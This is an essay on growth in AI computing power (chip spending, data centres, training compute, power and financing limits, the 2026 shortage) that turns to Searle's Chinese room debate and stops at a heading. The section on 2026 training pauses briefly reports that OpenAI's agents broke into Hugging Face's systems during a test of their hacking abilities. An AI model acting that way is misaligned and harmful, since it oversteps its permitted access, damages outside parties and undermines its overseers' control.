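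This split is only rough, because the two series cover different periods and use different measures. The price-performance series runs from 2023 to 2025, while the growth rate for new capacity covers 2024 to 2026. The price-performance series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. The series for new capacity compares chips at 8 bits. One of Nvidia's B300 processors counts as about 2.5 H100s in that series, but the same generation of chip counts as nearly four in the price-performance series. If price-performance were measured at 8 bits, it would have grown less, and spending would account for more of the total.

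Spending data support the estimate of 1.7. In Epoch AI's table, spending on the 24 chips in its price-performance series totals about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, which means it grew by a factor of about 1.75 a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar growth rate, about 70% a year, for capital spending by the largest cloud companies.

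The balance between money and better chips changed a great deal from year to year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, 2025 dollars | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | – | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in performance per dollar | – | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |

In 2024, capacity grew mainly because companies spent three times as much. Part of that increase reflects better coverage, since the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin that year. In 2025, spending grew far more slowly, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled the computing power each dollar bought.

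Prices also depend on who is selling. In the series, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its suppliers for that chip, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress.

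Over a longer period, the price-performance of AI chips shows no sign of slowing. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, again adjusted for number length. Its price-performance is therefore 37 times better, an average gain of 49% a year over nine years, which matches the rate for all AI chips since 2023. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a slower long-run rate across chip generations, with price-performance doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Both rates are faster than the doubling every three to five years that AI Impacts found for general computing hardware. The sceptics' claim about price therefore holds for computers in general but not for the chips that AI runs on.

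### The largest data centres and supercomputers

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted the growth rate to only ten record-holding sites, and it had estimated the sizes of several from satellite images and permits. When it varied the data at random to allow for errors, most results fell between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

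The current record may stand for about a year, because Epoch AI expects no site with meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites that should open soon afterwards, one in Cedar Rapids with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion with about 3.7 million, would bring the record back to the trend. A year without a new record would be weak evidence about the world's total capacity, because companies will still be opening and expanding other sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100-equivalents each by November.

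Data centres are also using more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year, most of which must come from chips that do more calculation per watt. This is close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading supercomputers between 2019 and 2025.

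The computing power of leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, based on 57 machines that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started work. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the cost of the hardware by a factor of 1.9. Computing power grew faster in companies' leading machines, by a factor of 2.7 a year, than in those of public bodies, where the factor was 1.9. Companies' share of the total computing power in the data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

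The estimated growth rate also depends on where the series starts. Several machines from 2017 and 2018, including Summit, were well above the later trend. Measured from Summit to Colossus, growth was only about 1.9 times a year. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the early machines were exceptional or whether their data miss others from that period. Many of the early machines ran scientific calculations, not large AI training runs. Growth in the machines used for AI was probably closer to 2.5 times a year than to 1.9, but the rate is less certain than the confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7 suggests.

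### Running models, and what the leading companies spend

A model produces its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. For each piece, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, though one reading can serve many users at once. The arithmetic units often sit idle while the weights arrive. AI agents add to the problem because they work through long documents and records of their own earlier steps, which also have to stay in memory.

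Peak operations per second are therefore a poor estimate of how much work a chip can do for agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, that also includes memory and communication between chips. Agentic capacity grew so much faster than 8-bit capacity because newer chips have improved more in what agents need than in raw arithmetic. Both figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

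The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. It could grow this fast partly because it used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity even at the end of 2025. No company can outgrow the industry indefinitely, because its share can't exceed 100%.

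Spending has risen almost as fast. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, spending is an imperfect measure of capacity. Better chips provide more computing power per dollar, but the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices.

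### Why GPT-5 broke the trend in training compute

Training compute has grown faster than any other measure in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the five largest language models at any time has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year, so each year a dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much training as the year before.

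The computing power used to train AI models grew fivefold a year, while leading supercomputers grew about half as fast. Companies made up the remaining factor of roughly two a year by training for longer and by using the largest machines for AI models. Earlier models had been much smaller than such machines could have handled. Neither source of growth can last. For example, a three-month training run would take two years if its length doubled three times.

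Each GPT model had used more training compute than the one before until GPT-5, released in August 2025, which probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier numbered versions had typically been about a hundred times larger than their predecessors. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its first stage of training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Some commentators took its smaller size as proof that making models larger no longer worked.

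Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a different explanation, that OpenAI chose to scale up the post-training of a smaller model instead of pretraining a larger one. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In post-training, which follows, it practises particular tasks, such as solving mathematical problems, and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed.

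An example with invented numbers shows why this could make sense. Suppose a large model needs 100 units of computation for pretraining and 1 for post-training. Increasing pretraining tenfold would take another 900 units, while increasing post-training tenfold would take only 9. If the gains are similar, a company will expand post-training first. It might give a smaller model 40 units of pretraining and 10 of post-training. That is about half the larger model's total, and the smaller model may still be better.

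There was also a commercial reason. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster". A smaller model also costs less to run for millions of users.

The saving is temporary because once post-training has grown tenfold a few times, it uses as much computing power as pretraining, and any further expansion raises the total substantially. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5. The drop in 2025 therefore came from a change in how OpenAI used its computing power, while its total capacity was growing fourfold a year. It is weak evidence that OpenAI had run short of computing power or that larger models had stopped improving.

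### Training compute since 2025

The trend since then is much harder to determine. The most advanced models are mostly closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private, and those developers rarely disclose how much computation went into them. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. In mid-2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown fivefold over that year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate appears to exist for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026.

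The growth rate of five times a year therefore rests mainly on models from 2020 to early 2025. If growth slowed after that, a curve fitted to the whole period would hardly show it. But the missing data don't prove a slowdown, and earlier signs of one proved unreliable. Epoch AI notes that its own February 2022 study found slower growth for large models since 2016, and that Lohn (2023) found a slowdown after about 2017. When Epoch AI later changed its definition of a frontier model, it found noticeably faster growth.

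The size of a final training run also matters less than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of the models it released. A company could double its computing power for research and development without making any single run larger.

The hardware for much larger training runs exists. Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, has a peak speed of about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. If the whole site worked on one model at a third of that speed, in about six days it could do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4, and in 100 days 17 times as much. In practice, its owner shares the site with other companies, including Anthropic, and a data centre does not always work as a single machine. But if training compute has stopped growing,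 a lack of chips is probably not the reason.

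## What could slow the growth next, and would AI progress slow with it?

Epoch AI measures sales of AI chips as growing about 2.5 times a year, which can't continue indefinitely because someone has to build, power and pay for the data centres. Forecasters disagree about which of these will limit growth first. They also disagree about how much a slowdown would matter, since AI can also improve through better methods.

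### Longer lead times

A company that wants a few hundred AI chips can rent them within days. One that wants millions has to wait for new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how the lead time, from planning a new AI model to releasing it, depends on the size of the investment in computing power:

| Investment | Main source of delay | Lead time |
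|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected it to reach that level around 2035.

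Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the rule on its own explains a delay of about two years. The rest of the delay presumably comes from the other assumption, that investors increase spending in steps and wait to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next. So far, companies have not waited. OpenAI's budget for computing power in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

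The two-year part of the delay is uncertain too. Later in the essay, Edelman and Ho mention eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and call four months plausible. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. In 2025 Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI's more recent forecast. The forecasts may differ partly because large sites open one building at a time.

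### How long a training run can usefully last

Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. But a very long training run is wasteful, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish on the same day.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a training run can usefully last. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and deadline, and computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year. Chips bought L years before the deadline can run for L years, but they provide only e^(−gL) times as much computing power per dollar as chips on sale at the deadline. The total computation is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. If only hardware improves, the 2022 estimate of g = 0.281 gives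 a best length of about 3.6 years.

Better training methods have the same effect as better chips, so their growth rate adds to g and shortens the optimal training run. Epoch AI has since updated both rates, and now estimates that algorithmic progress triples the value of each unit of computation every year (a continuous rate of 1.10) and that computation per dollar grows 1.35 times a year (0.30). The limit is then 1/(1.10 + 0.30) years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the longest runs would reach it around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

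In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which developers install new chips during a run but keep the training method they started with. Developers then have no reason to delay the start until their budgets grow, and the limit becomes 10.2 months. That calculation uses the slower 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress. With the newer estimate, the same formula gives about 6.7 months. At its growth rate of 40% a year, training time would rise from the lower limit to the higher one in only 15 months, so the choice between them doesn't change the forecast much.

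Developers may not reason this way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, found that past training runs had stayed within every proposed limit except the shortest, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers behave. Epoch AI replied in a comment that other considerations also affect the length of a run, but that the argument still gives a convincing upper limit.

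If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year (5/1.4) instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

### The leading companies' share of world capacity

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That leaves room for their computing capacity to grow faster than the world total for a few more years.

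Suppose their share was 25% and their computing power quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If world capacity triples each year, as it did in 2025, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. If world capacity grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, as chip sales have, their share grows by a factor of 1.6 a year.

| End of year | Share if world capacity grows 3 times a year | Share if it grows 2.5 times a year |
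|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25% | 25% |
| 2026 | 33% | 40% |
| 2027 | 44% | 64% |
| 2028 | 59% | 102% |
| 2029 | 79% | – |
| 2030 | 105% | – |

Fourfold growth would therefore have to end during 2030 in the first case and by the end of 2028 in the second. It would probably end sooner, because other companies need chips too, and Google and Meta alone own about a third of the world's AI computing power. The three companies' computing power could then grow no faster than the world total, by a factor of 3 or 2.5 a year.

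To keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips.

The leading companies also get capacity from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increases Anthropic's computing power but not the three companies' combined share.

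### Electricity, memory chips and factories

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to a July 2026 overview by Epoch AI. Anthropic projected in 2025 that the American AI industry alone would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. OpenAI forecasts that its own capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

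Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* why suppliers can't respond quickly. Many data centres need gas turbines, but demand had been flat for a decade, and turbine makers did not expect AI companies to ask for several times as many. Memory chips are already scarce, and their manufacturers want to expand but lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. The few companies that can build these halls are fully booked.

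Suppliers also have reason to be cautious. A chip factory is so expensive that it loses money unless it runs near full capacity, so building one based on a customer's forecast is a large risk. TSMC nevertheless planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

These shortages limit how fast capacity can grow over the next few years, but not permanently, because high prices encourage suppliers to build new plants, even if those take years to open. In the meantime, AI companies can outbid other buyers. Heim expects the memory shortage to make smartphones more expensive, so some of AI's growth comes from using memory that would otherwise have gone into other products. AI companies can gain less this way as their share of memory production grows.

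### Can companies keep paying for it?

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that their combined spending would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, but Microsoft would not reach it until the third quarter of 2028.

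The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' average forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If spending then grew 70% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, around 5% of the world's present economic output. Investors seem very unlikely to pay that much unless AI is already earning enormous sums.

When spending exceeds cash flow, companies can still borrow, sell shares or use their savings. All five remain profitable. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. The five now also raise money through large leases, according to FactSet (2026).

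Some people in the industry think capital is already the main limit. The Information put this view forward in its report on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and depend on borrowed money, so they have an interest in the question. The report quotes an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after tracing how lenders paid for Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

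Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and would be repaid later, pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

This is good evidence that capital wasn't the immediate limit in 2026, at least for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. But suppliers who profit from each sale are also guaranteeing the buyer's debts. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, these suppliers would lose sales and owe money to lenders at the same time, and the supply of credit could shrink quickly.

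### The shortage of 2026

Demand has so far been strong enough to justify the expansion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on short requests. The estimate was 500 million a second for requests that come with 128,000 tokens of text, which can happen in long programming sessions.

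Epoch AI expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. It has no direct measure of demand, but the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has the total for all providers, according to an outside estimate. If demand for computing power really grew that fast, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. Token counts can mislead, though, because a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one. At the time of the estimate, supply was still enough for all the world's short requests, and the shortage was most likely for long ones.

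Customers had begun to notice a shortage by then. In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money on idle chips if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little.

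A shortage of this kind is weak evidence that growth has stopped, since it arises when demand grows even faster than supply. But it can slow research, because companies have to divide their chips between serving customers and running experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gave research more than half of its computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a company's total capacity quadrupled while research's share fell from 50% to 40%, the computing power for research would grow by a factor of only 3.2.

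### Training pauses in August and September 2026

Companies can also slow down by choice. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

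OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

Short pauses in training have little effect on the growth of computing power. If training compute grows fivefold a year, two weeks of growth is about 6%, and companies keep installing chips during the pause. Six months of growth is more than a doubling, although a developer that paused for that long could recover part of it by using the larger stock of chips when training resumed.

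### Would AI progress slow too?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a statistic from the research organisation METR. An AI agent has a one-hour time horizon if it completes about half of the software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

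Let Y be the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, E the computing power used for experiments, and A the quality of the methods, so that doubling A is as good as doubling C. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. In the second, methods improve through experiments. A larger λ makes extra experiments more productive, and a larger β makes new ideas harder to find as methods improve.

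Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the level where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If C and E both grow at the rate g, then:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

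Both Y and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Steady growth in two quantities doesn't show that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also looked for the same relationship in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope in both families. That slope, ε, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

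This test provides only limited support. It covers just two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models, possibly in part because Llama's developers trained small and large models on the same amount of text. Correcting for this improved the fit.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, under which computing power grows near its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are shorter for easier milestones, because agents reach them before the slowdown has lasted long. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come two years late, or seven years late if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real.

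All these delays depend on the assumption that only experiments, and therefore computing power, limit the improvement of methods. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But if AI systems could do most of the research, and good ideas could replace large experiments, the delays might be much shorter.

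Newer data also fit the model poorly. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues had found that the horizon and OpenAI's computing power grew at almost the same rate, so their model would need computing power to grow about 17-fold a year too, but OpenAI's grew only about fourfold. Something else, such as better post-training, must have contributed, so slower growth in computing power may delay progress less than they predict.

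OpenAI's plans have grown since the forecast, with the $50 billion commitment for 2026 and a 2027 target that would raise its power capacity to about six times the 2025 level. Higher spending would bring the nearer milestones forward but have less effect on the distant ones, because a company that expands faster now also reaches the limits on its share of world capacity sooner.

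## Can more computation produce understanding in principle?

Limits on chips, electricity and money affect when human-level AI arrives only if more computation helps machines understand. Searle argued that it can't, at least for understanding as content. If he was right, a computer a billion times faster than today's would be no closer to knowing what its words mean. Some of his critics reply that he looked for understanding in the wrong place, and others that he ignored how much difference speed and size can make.

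### The Chinese room

Searle introduced his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and gave a simpler version in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside hand in strings of characters. He finds their shapes in the book, puts together other characters according to its rules and hands those out. Unknown to him, the strings are questions, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Asked for his favourite colour, he replies that it is blue, though he also likes green. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese.

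In the 1990 version, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape and never by meaning (they have syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things in the world (they have semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore running a program is not, by itself, enough to produce a mind.

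The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people dispute the first two. The story of the room is meant to support the third.

None of the premises is about speed, memory or the number of symbols. If Searle worked a million times faster and had a library of rule books, he would give better answers sooner, but he would still have only shapes to go by. Replacing one worker with many does not help either. Searle imagines a gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one cell in a neural network, and none of them learns any Chinese. A machine that works one step at a time can also carry out any computation that a parallel machine can, only more slowly. So if the argument works against a pocket calculator, it works equally well against the largest data centre.

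Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He left open whether engineers could build a thinking machine from silicon. But he thought such a machine would need the brain's power to cause thoughts, and he saw no reason to expect a program to supply it. He compared this to a computer simulation of a stomach, which doesn't digest pizza even if it is accurate.

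One objection is that some simulations do what they simulate, as a simulated calculator really does add. Much of the dispute is over whether understanding is more like digesting or more like adding. Searle answered that even a calculator adds only for people who read its display as numbers, while the circuit changes voltages.

### Searle's exchange with Kurzweil

Searle applied the argument to growth in computing power in "I Married a Computer", his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about faster machines for the sake of argument, but concluded that more computing power "by itself moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine". His main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, gave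 each final position a score and chose the move that led to the best one. Searle argued that the machine had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces and not for dance steps, and that a man who had never heard of chess could win games by following the same rules from a book.

That sentence is about consciousness, while the Chinese room argument is about meaning. Searle moved freely between the two, but someone could accept that a machine has no feelings and still think its words mean something.

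Kurzweil answered Searle in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He complained that Searle had hardly mentioned the reverse engineering of the brain, which Kurzweil called his main thesis, and argued that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that did not understand. He also objected to Searle's Chinese Room argument, saying that a convincing program would have to be as complex as a brain, so the man in the room would spend millions of years following billions of pages of instructions. In Kurzweil's view, the man is only the central processor, and the understanding is spread across the program and the notes the man makes. He compared this to his own brain, which understands English although none of its nerve cells does.

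He was right about the scale. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person working without breaks would need more than 30 years to process a single word in one layer of a neural network with 100 million weights. But Searle replied that he had never supposed anyone could finish the job. He was arguing that symbol manipulations, "even billions of them", do not amount to meaning.

Kurzweil's appeal to the competent questioner does not answer Searle's argument, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. The appeal works only if perfect answers require content, which is what the two men disagreed about. Kurzweil also said he was describing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, not simulations. Searle found the phrase ambiguous. A calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives, but not in the thoughts that accompany them.

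### Could the whole system understand?

Kurzweil's remark about the central processor is a version of what philosophers call the systems reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it, the story leads readers to focus on the wrong agent. The man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and baskets might.

Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, he argued, so neither would the system.

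This is less conclusive than it sounds, because something can be true of a process in a person's head without being true of the person. After memorising the rules, Searle could say in Chinese that his favourite colour was blue and in English that it was red. A bilingual friend might reasonably suspect that he had two sets of preferences in his head. That wouldn't prove that the second set belonged to a mind, but it suggests that asking Searle in English is a poor way to find out whether it did.

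Searle had a better argument for the third premise, which applies to the whole system. Suppose he treats the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle claimed that there is no limit to such readings and that nothing in the symbols makes one of them correct. However, he did not prove the first claim. A short string of characters can mean many things, but it is far from obvious that anyone could read hours of varied conversation as sensible stock-market predictions. Other critics would settle the meaning by giving the computer cameras and arms, which raises the question of grounding.

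### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who worked closely with brain science, replied to Searle in the same issue of the magazine with *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but denied that this justified his third premise, which they thought already contained nearly all of the conclusion. To show the flaw, they built a parallel argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

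| | Searle's argument | The parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Syntax alone is not enough for semantics | Forces alone are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs alone are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |
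| Supporting story | A man shuffles symbols, and no understanding appears | A man waves a magnet in a dark room, and no light appears |

Maxwell was right, so something must be wrong with the argument in the right-hand column. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but moving it back and forth once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, and their frequency is too low for the eye to detect by a factor of about 10^15. A critic in the 1860s could not have learned this by looking into the dark room, and he could have wrongly insisted that frequency was irrelevant because the room already contained everything Maxwell's theory required.

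The Churchlands made a similar point about the gym. The human brain has about 10^11 nerve cells with 10^3 connections each, so a fair imitation with one person per connection would need about 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a crowd could do. The Churchlands thought that if its members copied the brain's wiring faithfully, the natural assumption would be that the crowd as a whole could think, though very slowly.

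The analogy with light is inexact. Maxwell's dark room contains waves of the same kind as light, only too slow to see, whereas the Churchlands held that the Chinese room contains no understanding. So they were not arguing that a small computer already has some understanding that more speed would make noticeable. They doubted that conventional programs would ever produce a mind, because such programs had done badly at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects. They expected more from parallel networks, and thought the right organisation mattered there as well as the amount of computation.

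Searle replied that the comparison with light fails if the Churchlands meant symbols as abstract patterns. Physicists can explain light in terms of electromagnetic waves because the waves cause things to happen, whereas abstract patterns cause nothing. If the Churchlands meant the physical machine that runs the program, the comparison might hold, but they would have given up the idea that a program can produce a mind whatever it runs on.

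A wing can be made of wood or aluminium because its shape is what lifts the aircraft. A running program might likewise have its effects because of how it is organised, in any material that can carry that organisation. This leaves open whether understanding is one of those effects. Searle thought it was not, and he called his third premise a logical truth, so no experiment could count against it. The Churchlands treated the premise as a guess about nature that research might overturn, as it had overturned confident claims about light and life. Anyone who shares Searle's view of the premise has no reason to look for signs of understanding as computing power grows.

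### Dennett on speed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that speed mattered, though not as a way of turning symbols into content. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) distinguished Searle's conclusion from the similar-sounding claim that no digital computer could be programmed to control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. He considered this second claim coherent and possibly true, simply because computers might be too slow.

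He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but a decision that takes the fast machine one second takes the slow one nearly twelve days, so only the fast one can steer a body through traffic. Its speed gives it a causal power that the slow one lacks. Speed matters only relative to the surroundings. If everything happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

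On this view, growth in computing power can determine whether a machine copes with the world. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. A single H100 chip is rated at about twice Sejnowski's figure in 8-bit arithmetic. Dennett warned that the estimate might be far too low if molecules inside nerve cells do some of the brain's computing, but he thought this unlikely. Unless molecules do contribute in this way, a lack of raw speed is probably no longer the obstacle he worried about.

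Searle did not think slowness mattered, since someone who thinks slowly is still thinking. Suppose a doctor could slow every process in a diner's brain by a factor of a million. The diner would be helpless, but her thought that the fish is raw, spread over several days, would presumably still be about the fish. The example supports Searle if the question is about content. Dennett did not accept that content was a separate question. He thought that the right program, running fast enough to deal with the world, could give something a mind "in the only sense that makes sense".

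### The lookup table

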